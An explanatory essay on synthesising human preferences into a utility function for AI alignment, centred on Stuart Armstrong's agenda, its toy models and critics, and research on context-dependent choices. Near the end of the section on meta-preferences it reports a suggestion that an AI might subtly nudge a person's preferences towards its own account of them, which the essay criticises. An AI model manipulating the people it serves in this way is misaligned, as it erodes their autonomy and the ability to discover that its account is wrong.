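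Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that part of what makes someone a person is caring which of their desires they act on. His example is an unwilling addict, who wants a drug and wants not to want it. In 1974 Richard Jeffrey put the idea in terms of decision theory. A smoker can prefer smoking to abstaining and also prefer to have the opposite preference, without contradicting herself, because the two preferences are about different things. Around the same time, Amartya Sen suggested that people can rank whole orderings of the options. Someone might rank a selfish ordering below a generous one even while acting on the selfish one.

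Taken literally, this would require people to rank every possible ordering of the foods. Three foods have six strict orderings, but ten have 3,628,800, and nobody has ranked that many orderings. People often don't need a complete ranking of the foods either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who knows she prefers one of five objects to the rest has no need to rank the other four. People do seem to have partial preferences about their preferences, such as "I wish I cared less about sweets".

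### Fragments of mental models

In 2019 Stuart Armstrong published a research agenda for assembling such fragments into one utility function, for one person at one moment. It is the most detailed alignment proposal to give preferences about preferences a separate role. He put the chance that it would lead to a safe AI at 10 per cent or somewhat more, and the chance that some of its ideas would help other methods at 95 per cent. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he divides the work into finding the pieces of a person's preferences and then joining them. He says the first step matters more because it determines what counts as a preference, though people mostly argue with him about the second.

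A partial preference exists within a person's mental model of some small part of the world. It compares situations that differ in one respect while everything else stays the same. *Simple and composite partial preferences* gives everyday examples, such as judging one painting better than another or finding something embarrassing. In the interview, Armstrong describes someone who is going to a film and would like a friend to come. The model contains the film, the person and the friend's presence or absence. Nearly everything else in the universe could change without affecting the preference, so it doesn't establish what the person would want in general.

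Armstrong looks for preferences in people's mental models because, as he and Mindermann had shown, behaviour alone can't reveal what someone prefers. He admits that counting these models as preferences is itself an assumption that doesn't come from the data. But it lets him define a lie clearly, as a gap between what someone says and what she models as better, so an assistant that suspected the dieter of pretending in front of her doctor would know what it was trying to correct. The drawback is that two people who behave identically in every situation could have different preferences, and only someone who could inspect their mental models could tell.

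This definition covers approving and predicting pleasure much better than it covers wanting. When the dieter pictures herself slimmer or imagines the taste of cake, she is comparing situations in a model. The cocaine users who pressed one button more often without realising it may have had no model in which that button was better. Armstrong allows for subconscious partial preferences, such as the fear of touching a fire, but they become awkward when people don't endorse them. A nervous flyer would rather lose her fear of flying, but on a rollercoaster she wants to feel some fear without being crippled by it.

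Every partial preference has a weight, which is its strength relative to the others. In *Relative exchange rate between preferences*, Armstrong would ideally copy the trade-offs people actually make rather than decide on them in advance. This requires the AI to imagine the person in situations where some of her preferences are far more or less satisfied than they are now. For example, the dieter might give up a lot of her principles for a biscuit after a week without sugar, but none of them once she has eaten ten.

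Armstrong needed several attempts to define all this formally. In *Partial preferences and models*, he describes a world by the values of N variables and splits the description into a part y, which the preference is about, and a background z. A partial preference picks two values of y, y⁺ and y⁻, and ranks y⁺ + z above y⁻ + z for the backgrounds the model covers. For the film, y⁺ is the friend coming along and y⁻ is the friend staying at home. He then noticed, in *Toy model piece #1*, that two values can't express a thought as simple as "the more people smile, the better the world is". By *Toy model piece #4*, he was using operations that turn one world into another and can be repeated to link worlds into a chain. Examples are replacing a chocolate ice cream with a kick in the groin, or removing one person.

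### Six categories with different rules

Armstrong sorts partial preferences into six categories. The examples in the table are the dieter's.

| Category | Example | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. About the world | She wants schools to stop selling sweets | Added to the others by weight |
| 2. About her own identity | She wants to be someone who keeps promises | Added, or combined so that none falls too low |
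| 3. About her other preferences | She wishes she cared less about sweets | Raises or lowers their weights |
| 4. About the method of synthesis | She thinks settled preferences should count for more than wavering ones | Changes how the calculation works |
| 5. Self-referential | She distrusts every simple rule about preferences, which is itself a simple rule | Left unsolved |
| 6. About the outcome as a whole | She wants no result that would be a disaster | Used to check the design and the result |

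This scheme gives each kind of preference its own part in the calculation, unlike most of the formulas for liking, wanting and approving. Armstrong tries to build in as few divisions as he can. He separates preferences about the world from preferences about identity because he thinks a mistake there would be serious, and he leaves most other distinctions to the person. For instance, the scheme has no category for moral preferences. In *Moral as a preference label*, he treats the priority people give to morality as a meta-preference that whatever they label "moral" should weigh more. The label's boundaries are unclear, since many people have nearly moral feelings about popular culture. Approving could work the same way, with the dieter's considered judgements counting for more than her cravings only to the extent that she thinks they should.

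### How the pieces become one function

The synthesis has six steps.

1. Collect her partial preferences, including those that a short hypothetical question would bring to mind.
2. Group similar ones and generalise each group to every situation. A fear of mugging might become a dislike of violence and theft anywhere.
3. Put the groups on a common scale, using her own trade-offs where she has them.
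4. Multiply each group by its weight and add them up.
5. Let her meta-preferences raise or lower the weights, then add again.
6. Let her preferences about the method change the earlier steps.

Meta-preferences can apply to other meta-preferences, so Armstrong orders them so that each refers only to those below it, and works from the top down. Being higher in the order doesn't make a preference stronger, so a vague wish to live up to some formal standard need not overrule a strong love for a particular person. Every step has a default, so the process reaches an answer even for someone who has never thought about any of this.

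The process also removes factual mistakes. If someone wants to date a colleague because he thinks it would make him happy and respected, the AI records happiness and respect as the preferences, and steers him away from the colleague if he is wrong about this. The process doesn't remove bad character, so a selfish person gets a selfish utility function.

Armstrong accepts the preference that simple preferences should get extra weight, which concerns the method, but he rules out "the final function should be simple" because it concerns the result. *Toy model #6* treats even reasoning as one method among others for resolving contradictions, which a person can endorse to a greater or lesser degree. People don't always change their minds when they can't find the flaw in an argument, which is probably sensible if they aren't very good at finding flaws.

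The fourth step, adding up, is harder than it looks. Armstrong first turned each partial preference into a utility function over all worlds, indifferent to anything outside the mental model, and summed these functions. He reports in *Toy model piece #5* that this fails. A chain of four foods shows one way it can fail. Suppose the dieter prefers cake to biscuits, biscuits to crackers and crackers to celery, each with a weight of 1. If every comparison gives ½ to the better food and −½ to the worse, cake ends up with ½ and celery with −½, but biscuits and crackers tie on 0 even though she prefers biscuits.

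His replacement finds the utilities whose differences best match those the comparisons imply, which here would space the foods one unit apart. When comparisons conflict, the result is a compromise. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, each with weight 1, the first two together imply a gap of 2 between A and C, while the third implies a gap of 1. The method sets the gap at 4/3.

### Caring less about sweets

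In Armstrong's toy model, published later in 2019, a meta-preference adds to or subtracts from the weights of other preferences. Suppose the dieter's preference for sweets has a weight of 5, her preference for health 3, and her wish to care less about sweets also 3. The wish reduces the weight of sweets from 5 to 2, so health outweighs them. The table shows the effect on four things she could eat, with made-up scores from 0 to 1 for how well each satisfies the two preferences.

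| Option | Sweets | Health | Total before the wish (5 and 3) | Total after it (2 and 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole packet of biscuits | 1 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Half the packet | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| A baked apple | 0.8 | 0.9 | 6.7 | 4.3 |

If there are only biscuits in the house, the wish changes the assistant's choice from the whole packet to nothing, as would any wish with a weight above 2. If there is also a baked apple, the assistant chooses the apple with or without the wish. Armstrong expects this to happen often, because human preferences are rarely exact opposites. He suggests that an altruist with murderous impulses could combine charity work with violent online games. But a weighted sum finds a compromise like this only when one of the options satisfies both preferences well, and in this example it never selects half a packet.

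With subtraction, the result depends on how the AI groups the dieter's preferences in the second step, and she may have no opinion about that grouping. If her fondness for sweets is recorded as five separate preferences, for cake, chocolate, toffee, ice cream and biscuits, each with a weight of 1, her wish removes all five. If it is recorded as a single preference with a weight of 5, the same wish leaves a weight of 2.

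### Why Armstrong wants a utility function

People's preferences are far from being a utility function, and Armstrong doesn't claim otherwise. He wants one mainly because it tends to be stable. In the interview, he argues that as people gain more control over their own minds, they will be under pressure to make their preferences consistent, since inconsistent preferences waste value. He would rather choose a good stable function now than let inconsistent preferences drift into a stable state that nobody chose. A utility function is also easier to transfer between AI systems or situations. The stability argument supports wanting some consistent function but doesn't help in choosing one, because a function that valued only stamps would be just as stable.

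He rejects reflective equilibrium, in which a person revises her preferences and meta-preferences until they all agree, for the same reason. Completely flat preferences would also agree perfectly. He thinks losing preferences that matter is a far greater risk than ending up with an inelegant function.

Identity preferences are where a plain sum worries him, because he thinks they are more fragile than preferences about the world. Suppose the dieter wants to be honest and wants to be kind. A sum prefers a life in which she scores 9 for honesty and 1 for kindness to one in which she scores 4 for both, since 10 is more than 8. She might reasonably feel that in the first life she is no longer herself. Taking the lower score protects her, but it ignores the higher one completely. A smoothed minimum is less strict:

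S = −(1/λ) ln(e^(−λa) + e^(−λb))

The two scores are a and b, and a larger λ brings S closer to the true minimum. When λ is 1, S is about 1.0 for the lopsided life and about 3.3 for the balanced one.

### The robot that sorts bleggs and rubes

Armstrong tested the procedure by hand in *Full toy model for preference learning*. In his example, a robot stands in a room with bins and a conveyor belt that carries in "bleggs" (blue eggs) and "rubes" (red cubes). Careless training has left the robot with preferences that don't quite fit together. Its answers also change slightly each time someone rephrases a question, so each preference has an average weight and a spread.

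| Preference | Weight for rubes | Weight for bleggs | Rubes after the meta-preferences | Bleggs after the meta-preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right bin over wrong bin | 20 | 17 | 19 | 18 |
| Right bin over floor | 12 | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| Floor over wrong bin | 12 | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| Floor over conveyor belt | 2 | None | 0 | None |
| Each square further along the belt is worse | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

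The robot cares less about bleggs, so its preferences about them have weights 3 lower. For the floor and the belt, the weight would be −1, but weights can't be negative, so that preference doesn't exist. Its absence causes a problem later.

The weights for rubes contradict one another. Going from the wrong bin to the floor and then to the right bin should be worth 12 + 12 = 24, but the direct comparison says 20. Armstrong's published answer is a reward of 10.46 for the right bin and −10.46 for the wrong one. If x is that reward, his figure is the one that minimises

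12(x − 12)² + 12(x − 12)² + 20(2x − 20)²

where each squared term measures how far the reward departs from one comparison, and stronger comparisons count for more. The same calculation with 17, 9 and 9 gives his 8.60 for bleggs.

The values for the conveyor belt are stranger. The robot dislikes each step that an object takes towards the exit, so the intuitive values for a blegg are 0, −1, −2 and −3 on the four squares, and −4 once it has left the room. But the robot has no preference between a blegg on the belt and a blegg anywhere else, so its preferences don't determine how the two sets of values compare. Armstrong's default is to give each set an average of 0. The squares therefore get 2, 1, 0 and −1, and leaving the room gets −2. A blegg on the first square is now worth 2 more than a blegg on the floor, although the robot has no such preference. A belt with eight squares would start at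 4 and end at −4, so the penalty for losing a blegg would double just because the belt was longer.

Armstrong admits that these values are ugly, and he gives the robot two meta-preferences. The first, with a weight of 1, is that it should treat rubes and bleggs symmetrically, which moves each bin preference one point towards the middle. The second, with a weight of 2, is that only preferences involving bins should matter. The belt values range from 2 down to −4.44, the penalty for losing a rube, but this meta-preference acts on the weights behind them. Those weights are only 2 and 1, so it removes both. The formula then gives about 9.84 for rubes and 9.22 for bleggs.

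The next preference, which is about the method, is to reduce each weight by its spread so that wavering preferences count for less. That would give 9 and 8.40. The final function blends this version with the default one, in a proportion that depends on how much weight the designers gave the default. The designers have to choose that weight because nothing in the robot's mind determines it.

The robot also gets a colleague. Asked beforehand, it says it doesn't mind which of them fills the bins, but halfway through it turns out to care about doing at least its share. If U is what it has achieved and V is what its colleague has achieved, its preference is roughly the smaller of 2U and U + V. Only its own work raises that number while it is behind, but either robot's work does once it has caught up. If it has a meta-preference for going by its later judgement, the synthesis uses the preference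 about shares, even though the robot predicted it wouldn't care.

Armstrong sees three reasonable ways to extend the robot's preferences to unfamiliar objects such as purple cubes and eggs: ignore them, reward them in proportion to how much they resemble a rube or a blegg, or sort them into the two spare bins. The robot's existing preferences don't determine which to use. There is also a button that stops even stranger objects, some of them alive or floating, from arriving. Suppose one of these counts as half a rube and half a blegg. With the belt values in place, the robot could lose 4.44/2 + 2/2 = 3.22 by letting it leave the room, so a cautious robot might value the button at up to that much. Without the belt values, which the meta-preference against ugly numbers removed, the robot loses nothing by ignoring the object, so the button has no value and the robot no longer has its only reason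 to avoid things it doesn't understand.

The toy model is a limited test of the agenda. Armstrong wrote the robot's preferences himself, assumed that the AI already knew what each one referred to, and assumed that machine learning would recognise which differences in phrasing were unimportant. He says he would have preferred to use a real trained agent but couldn't find a suitable one.

### Whether there is anything to check against

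Charlie Steiner, an alignment researcher sympathetic to the project, argued that a person is a cluster of atoms with no utility function inside for the AI to discover, and that she has preferences only under some simplified model of her. Once the designers have chosen a model and a procedure, there are no further "actual preferences" for the AI to check its answer against. Armstrong largely agreed, and said this was one reason he speaks of synthesising a utility function rather than learning one. In his view, people have no consistent preferences, but an AI can still look for a good approximation that covers the contradictions.

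When he tried to rank the Star Wars films, he concluded that his ordering hadn't existed until he worked it out, and that it could have come out differently. One person's experience is weak evidence, but it will be familiar to most people who have made a top-ten list.

If several answers are possible, the designers' choices matter more. Armstrong hopes that all reasonable versions of the synthesis would at least avoid disaster. People have broad preferences as well as narrow ones, so if some combination of views about pain and autonomy implied killing everyone, a strong preference against killing everyone would count against it. He adds that a smart AI would recognise any failure that is obvious to us. A commenter on the agenda asked how the AI's intelligence could help if the synthesis was a separate procedure that gave it a finished function. Armstrong answered that he meant an AI approximating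 the ideal procedure for itself. That makes sense, but the AI would then need a reliable description of the procedure before anyone could trust its approximation.

The computer scientist Wei Dai doubted the second step of the synthesis. He values the existence of positive conscious experiences, but he can't tell whether an arbitrary physical system is having one, so he couldn't extend that preference to all possible worlds. People would try to do so through philosophy, and he didn't see how standard machine learning could. Armstrong conceded that it couldn't yet, but thought the problem arose earlier, in working out what the symbols in a person's head refer to.

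In his longer critique, *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, Steiner argues that the plan has too many hand-designed parts. Researchers in image recognition spent years designing features that made sense to them, and much larger models with almost no such features did better. He expects something similar for value learning, but he doesn't think size is enough. An AI trained only to predict people would tend towards a description more detailed than the one in which their values appear. The concept "healthy" and a list of facts about organs might lead to the same recommendations today, but they would lead to different answers about whether to become a cyborg.

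A commenter objected that different brains also encode the world differently, yet a traveller can learn the values of a foreign country. Steiner accepted that, as a result, people who agree about everyday cases end up far apart on trolley problems and utopias. The commenter then proposed that the AI find every reasonable generalisation of what someone has said, construct cases where those generalisations give different answers, and ask the person about them. Steiner replied that he doesn't trust people's answers about the far future, because they contradict themselves and haven't thought about it for nearly long enough. His objection seems right for the far future but much weaker for the dieter's preferences about biscuits, which the dieter has had plenty of time to think about.

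### Whether meta-preferences should rule

Frankfurt's example of the addict supports letting preferences about preferences override the preferences they concern. If the addict's craving has a weight of 10 and his wish to be rid of it has a weight of 4, Armstrong's rule leaves the craving with a weight of 6, and the AI should bring him the drug unless something else in his life outweighs that. But the addict regards the wish to be rid of the craving as his own. On this view, the two weights shouldn't be compared at all, because the strength of the craving is what he is complaining about.

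The case against letting meta-preferences override desires is clear in the example of a man who grew up ashamed of being attracted to other men, and who may strongly wish he weren't. An AI that gave priority to this wish would help him get rid of the attraction, when he probably needs different company instead. If Byrnes is right that people endorse the motives their friends would admire, many meta-preferences are like this to some degree. Under Armstrong's rule, a strong desire can at least survive a moderately strong wish against it. But the rule considers only the weights, so it doesn't distinguish the ashamed man from the addict, who has a different reason for his wish.

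Steiner argues that people often say things about how to reason about values that would be disastrous if implemented, so he trusts the result less with each extra level of meta-reasoning. Dai worries that if an AI uses the meta-preferences people have now, it may permanently fix their values before anyone knows how to do philosophy well. In the discussion under *A theory of human values*, an earlier post by Armstrong, a commenter replied that control has to pass at some point to a framework or reflection procedure chosen in advance, and that Armstrong's approach might already be close to that point. The commenter still had doubts about deriving a utility function from people who have no preference for having one.

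Some people feel strongly that objective moral truths, if they exist, should override everything else they want. Armstrong would give this feeling a large weight because it is strong, but not a dominant weight, since people have other strong feelings at other times. It would dominate only if the designers wrote that priority into the synthesis themselves.

It is also unclear how many stable meta-preferences people have. The dieter's wish to crave less is common. Fewer people have a view about how much such wishes should count, and views about those views must be very rare except among philosophers. When someone who trusts markets to solve everything starts to worry about global warming, she may well settle the conflict by how she feels and what the people around her think, rather than by any principle. A commenter on *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference* expects a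 good deal of people's real inconsistency to lie in their meta-preferences, and gives the example "I want to be able to follow my illegible whims". Any synthesis would have difficulty with this preference, because an AI could leave room for whims but would spoil them by predicting and scheduling them.

People also tend to reject values that someone else assigns to them. Armstrong expects that if an AI told a person what she really prefers, she would almost certainly reject its account, perhaps without objecting to anything in particular. He suggests involving her in constructing the function. More alarmingly, he also suggests that if we were confident the function was safe, we might want the AI to nudge her preferences subtly towards it. A reader asked why the AI shouldn't just let her change the function, since she would trust the AI less if she discovered the nudging. The reader is right,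 because an AI that can adjust her preferences until she agrees with its account of them has lost its best way of finding out that the account is wrong.

### Preferences that fit no reward function

A reward function that scores states of the living room gives an empty cupboard the same score no matter who emptied it, but the dieter may care a great deal about whether she emptied it herself. Armstrong calls preferences about how something comes about "gratifications". His other example is wanting to win a game by a clever move, not just to win.

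His solution is to let the utility function depend on the person's own state and on history as well as on the present state of the world, which also allows for rules such as not speaking ill of the dead. This works in principle, because one can always treat "an empty cupboard that she emptied" as a different state. But it loses much of the advantage of a utility function. Ten events that may or may not have happened give 1,024 possible histories, and a function that depends on which one occurred is harder to learn and to apply to a new situation.

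Some preferences are even harder to express as a utility function over states. Designers who want an AI that accepts correction would naturally score how it makes decisions, not the states it brings about. One reader of the agenda noted that they would have to convert that score into a utility over states, and that each conversion could introduce more errors. The reader agreed that some formal synthesis was necessary but was unsure that it should produce a utility function. A preference to reject any function that a machine computes is harder still to accommodate, since no such function can satisfy it.

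### From synthesis to concept extrapolation

In the 2019 interview, Armstrong said that human values are contradictory, changeable, open to manipulation and underdefined, and that the first three problems are relatively easy to deal with but the last is hard. Suppose a country elects someone dubious who begins to act in authoritarian ways. Citizens believe they should resist tyranny but put up with a bad government until the next election. This government has features of both, and they have no partial preference about it because they have never considered anything quite like it.

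The robot had the same problem with purple cubes, and Armstrong's later work focuses on it. By the 2022 AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he was studying how an AI should extend its goals when its model of the world changes. He describes a gain in capability as partly an improvement in that model. He expects the result to go badly wrong if the model changes while the goals keep their old definitions, so the goals have to change too.

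The agenda does suggest extending a goal to an unfamiliar case, such as the dieter's new sweetener, by looking at the ideas that usually accompany a concept. People who want "natural" food often think of it as healthy, traditional and non-polluting, and each of those ideas is easier to apply to an unfamiliar product than "natural" is. The assistant can buy the sweetener if the dieter associates sugar with weight, but probably shouldn't if she associates it with losing control at ten in the evening.

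## Preferences that depend on context

The dieter often ranks an apple and a biscuit differently from one time to the next. Her ranking can change with the wording of the question, the other options on offer, or her situation when she chooses. An AI system can add up or synthesise her preferences only if her ranking stays the same.

A 1990 experiment with coffee mugs is a classic example of the effect of wording. As Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) describe in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Daniel Kahneman and two colleagues asked students how much a mug was worth to them. One group chose between a mug and various sums of money. The other group got the mug first, then said at which prices they would sell it back. Both groups could go home with the same things, but the median valuation was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. The usual explanation,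 that people feel a loss more than an equal gain, accounts for the gap but doesn't show which valuation is right.

The decoy effect is a change in people's choices caused by adding an option that hardly anyone wants. The behavioural economist Dan Ariely offered 100 MIT students an online subscription to The Economist for $59, or print and online together for $125. Sixty-eight chose online alone. He offered another 100 students the same two subscriptions plus print alone for $125, a worse deal than getting both for the same price. Nobody chose print alone, but the number choosing online alone fell to 16, and the other 84 chose the combination.

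Amartya Sen argued that it can be reasonable to let the menu affect a choice. The reason can be manners, as it was for the dinner guest who wouldn't take the last apple, or information. In one of Sen's examples, an acquaintance invites you home for tea and you would like to go. If he offers you a choice of tea or cocaine, you decline, because you have learned something about him from the longer menu. Even Ariely's students may have learned something from the decoy, since it implied that the publisher thought print alone was worth $125. An assistant can't tell a reasonable menu effect from an unreasonable one from the choices alone.

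Infante and colleagues cite a field experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen as an example of preferences that depend on the situation. Workers picked a free snack for delivery a week later. Some chose just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when they were probably hungrier. The researchers varied the delivery time separately. For the same delivery time, those who chose in the late afternoon were more likely to pick something unhealthy. Being hungry when choosing isn't a good reason to want a Mars bar a week later, though being hungry when it arrives is.

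### What an unstable ranking does to a preference type

When the dieter's types conflict, her assistant still has three rankings to combine, but it lacks them if a single type depends on context. Suppose she rates her approval of eating a biscuit at 6 when the assistant calls it "a biscuit after dinner" and at 2 when it calls it "breaking your diet after dinner". These two ratings don't give the assistant the single number for approval that every formula for combining the types needs.

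The other preference types also depend on context. Wanting can reverse very quickly, as it did when Berridge's rats became short of salt. Reports of pleasure are also unreliable, because people judging their overall happiness give extra weight to whatever they are thinking about at the time. Infante and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that happiness data will reveal people's true preferences.

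A change in context can also look like a conflict between types. If an assistant sends the dieter a questionnaire on Sunday morning and watches what she eats at ten in the evening, it will find that she wants biscuits but disapproves of them. However, she might also approve of them at ten in the evening. To find out, the assistant would have to measure all three types in both situations. With two wordings and two menus as well, this would take 24 measurements for a single pair of foods, whereas the 2018 proposal uses one measurement of each type.

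### Making the context part of the preference

One fix is to include the context in the preference. The dieter prefers cake to an apple when she is hungry and an apple to cake when she is full, and these preferences don't contradict each other. Armstrong points out that much apparent inconsistency comes from context in this way. Someone who lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and spends weekends in San Jose travels in a circle for good reasons. Armstrong's own favourite film depends on his mood, and he wouldn't want to lose his moods, though he would like more control over them.

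The problem with this repair is that it can make any behaviour consistent by giving every occasion its own label. This brings back Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate explanation, in which the person never makes a mistake. Armstrong accepts that someone who goes too far in this direction turns every bias and mood swing into a true preference. Someone who doesn't go far enough reduces a person to a few simple quantities, and might conclude that the person should give up all their friends for delicious food.

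We can't use consistency to decide where to stop, because we have to decide which differences matter before we can call anyone inconsistent. Even the mug experiment depends on the assumption that one dollar is as good as another, which would be wrong for a coin collector. Armstrong uses meta-preferences to decide which differences matter. That seems fair for moods, since many people have views about them, but it won't always work, because a person's meta-preferences can depend on the wording too.

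*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) gives a practical reason to limit which features of a decision count as part of the option. If every feature counts, each option appears in only one decision, so a person's choices give no guidance about any other. The paper adds an argument that applies directly to an assistant that decides for someone. Suppose the option is "a biscuit that she chooses at ten in the evening". The assistant can only provide "a biscuit that the assistant chooses at ten in the evening", which is a new option, so her past choices give no guidance about it.

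Bernheim and Rangel's solution is to separate the conditions of an experience from the conditions of a choice. A condition belongs to the option if it stays the same whoever chooses, as the colour of a car does. The moment of choosing isn't part of the option, because its meaning changes when someone else chooses. On this test, the worker's hunger when the snack arrives is part of the option, and her hunger when she fills in the form isn't, which seems right. The test works less well for what Armstrong calls gratifications, such as the dieter's wish to empty the cupboard herself, because choosing is then part of what she values. They allow for other ways of separating the two kinds of condition.

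### Treating context as noise

The opposite fix is to assume that the dieter has a stable preference and that context pushes her answers away from it. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) does something similar for groups of annotators, assuming that each comparison has a true answer and that each annotator has her own pattern of errors. The method starts with a guess at the true answers, estimates how often each annotator departs from them, uses those error rates to improve the guess, and repeats. This works well if the annotators are all trying to answer the same question. But if one annotator goes by pleasure while her colleagues go by their considered judgement, the method will probably rate her as unreliable.

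Behavioural economists often treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without them, an approach Infante and colleagues call preference purification. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, for example, describe bad decisions as ones people wouldn't have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues object that this approach assumes an "inner rational agent" trapped inside a psychological shell, and that nobody has shown that this agent would have stable preferences.

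They use the example of Joe, who eats in a cafeteria and takes cake or fruit, whichever is displayed more prominently. The manager wants to know which he really prefers, so she imagines SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but none of his limitations. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the fruit would do for Joe's health and how much Joe would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not determine which is better overall. If they don't, SuperReasoner still feels drawn to whichever food is at the front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it. His choices would then depend on the display just as Joe's do. If rationality required a fixed ranking, SuperReasoner would have to make one up, and there would be no reason to attribute it to Joe.

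One could defend the idea of an inner agent by identifying it with the slow, reflective system of thought that psychologists already distinguish from a fast, automatic one. Infante and colleagues reply that the reflective system evolved later, as an addition to the automatic one. It may mostly help out when the automatic system gets stuck, so we shouldn't assume that it could produce a complete set of preferences on its own.

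*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural from structural rationality and arguing that the latter doesn't require an inner agent. If structural rationality depends on how well someone's attitudes fit together, this argument would answer the complaint about psychology. It wouldn't obviously help the cafeteria manager, since ranking cake first and ranking fruit first could fit Joe's other attitudes equally well.

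The argument still allows some context-dependent choices to have a right answer. Infante and colleagues accept that people who pick the more expensive of two tariffs for identical energy are making a mistake, because the standard for judging that choice doesn't depend on how they see the tariffs. Similarly, if the dieter has a nut allergy, the menu's wording shouldn't affect whether her assistant orders the praline, but her preference between two harmless puddings is much more like Joe's.

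### Counting only the rankings that hold everywhere

Bernheim and Rangel consider all the choice situations that count as evidence, each made up of a menu and the conditions in which the person chooses from it. They say that x is unambiguously chosen over y, written x P* y, if she never chooses y in these situations when x is available. If her choices between x and y conflict, P* does not rank them.

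A student might value a mug at $3.12 when choosing and $7.12 when selling. Under either wording, she prefers the mug to $2 and prefers $10 to the mug, so P* ranks both pairs. P* doesn't rank the mug against $5, because she would take the $5 when choosing but keep the mug when selling. A smaller wording effect would leave a narrower range of amounts unranked against the mug, and with no effect P* would be an ordinary preference ranking.

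P* cannot contain a cycle, however erratic the choices are. Suppose cake were unambiguously chosen over biscuits, biscuits over an apple, and the apple over cake. Someone offered all three would have to take one, but each would be ruled out by another on the menu, which is a contradiction. When offered two options at a time, the coffee drinker prefers one lump of sugar to two, two to three, and three to one. If she takes one lump when all three options are available, P* still ranks one above two and two above three, but it no longer ranks three against one, because she has now chosen each when the other was available.

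Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other criterion ranks more pairs than P* without sometimes overruling a choice that counts as evidence. But P* leaves some pairs unranked, and counting more situations as evidence can remove rankings but never add them. They give the example of a shopper who takes strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour, but leaves with nothing when there are thirty. P* leaves open whether she is better off with nothing, or whether thirty jars overwhelmed her and she is better off with strawberry.

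Someone therefore has to decide which situations count. Bernheim and Rangel would allow an analyst to leave out those that confuse or manipulate the chooser, but other cases are harder. If the dieter turns down biscuits in the morning and accepts them at night, one analyst might discard the night-time choice as a lapse of self-control. Another might discard the morning choice because she underestimates then how much she would enjoy the biscuits. Her choices alone don't show which analyst is right. If both situations count, eating the biscuits and leaving them are equally defensible under P*.

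One could apply the same test within each preference type and keep only the dieter's approvals that hold when the question is reworded. Those approvals would probably be a better input than a single questionnaire, but the assistant would still have to act in cases where none of them hold. For example, someone has to choose whether the cake or the fruit goes at the front of the shelf, and for a person like Joe, that choice determines what he eats.

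### Questions that nobody has asked her

Armstrong's synthesis uses judgements that a person has never made, so it depends heavily on wording. He calls a person's values underdefined when she has no strong opinion and her answer could vary widely with how the question is worded. Even her settled preferences are mostly out of mind until something prompts them.

*One-step hypothetical preferences* defines a hypothetical as a brief event, such as a question from a friend, an email or something on television, that leads a person to picture a situation and judge it. The AI would estimate how the person would react to every such event that might happen over a short period, perhaps a week. It wouldn't stage the events, since there are far too many. Each event has to be short and the first in its period, so that the estimate captures the person's initial reaction and not the result of a long conversation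 with the AI.

A one-step hypothetical raises an issue that a person has never considered, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. Armstrong describes this as the smallest possible extrapolation of the person's values. The AI asks what they would think when they first encountered the problem, rather than what they would think if they were wiser.

A reader asked whether such questions reveal hidden preferences or force people to make a choice that they then stick to for consistency. Someone might answer at random about the Neanderthals and find reasons later. Armstrong replied that he expects a bit of both. He says the answers will sometimes contradict one another, depending on phrasing and timing, and more often than answers to familiar questions do. But he doesn't expect them to be completely random, and he thinks the pattern of which phrasings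 lead to which answers is informative. He says the later rationalising doesn't matter because the AI won't put all these questions to anyone.

He is right that a question nobody asks can't commit her to anything. But if a question's phrasing creates her answer, even a perfect prediction of that answer doesn't reveal a preference she already had. Another reader said that he has no preference between tea and coffee until someone asks, and that the question affects what he then pictures, such as a large coffee and a small tea. Armstrong thought that the reader's tastes, his general wish for pleasure and his views about how to make such choices might settle it. That is plausible for drinks, but she may have very few underlying preferences or views about the Neanderthals for the AI to find. If nine of the AI's ten phrasings mention suffering and one mentions cost, the majority answer may reflect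 the choice of phrasings more than her preferences.

A commenter had a different worry, that someone might judge an apple better than an orange today and the reverse tomorrow. One can treat this as a preference that depends on a condition. The commenter agreed, but worried that because this condition had been so easy to overlook, an AI built on the same formal model might overlook others.

### How often people change their answers

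In *Moral Change or Noise?* (AAAI 2026), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues measured how stable people's moral choices are over days. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including years of life gained, number of dependent children, past violent crimes and time on the waiting list. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of them appeared twice in every session. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions, spread over up to two weeks.

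On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated comparison about 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the comparison. Their answers were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. They changed their answers more often when the features were evenly split, when they considered more features, and when they took longer to answer.

Keswani and colleagues conclude that the changes aren't just random noise. The link with difficulty is weak evidence for this, because random errors would also reverse close decisions more often than easy ones. The models they fitted to each person's answers in each session are better evidence. A person's models agreed less when the sessions were further apart, which a constant amount of noise wouldn't produce, though the correlation was only −0.12. The researchers also shuffled the order of the features and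 the position of the patients each time, so the layout may have caused some of the changed answers.

They then divided participants by whether their answers and fitted models were stable. Standard preference models, each trained on one person's answers, had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unstable in both respects than for the 147 who were stable in both. Part of this gap is unavoidable, since no model can correctly predict two different answers to the same question. In three of the four tests, accuracy for the unstable group also fell as time passed after training.

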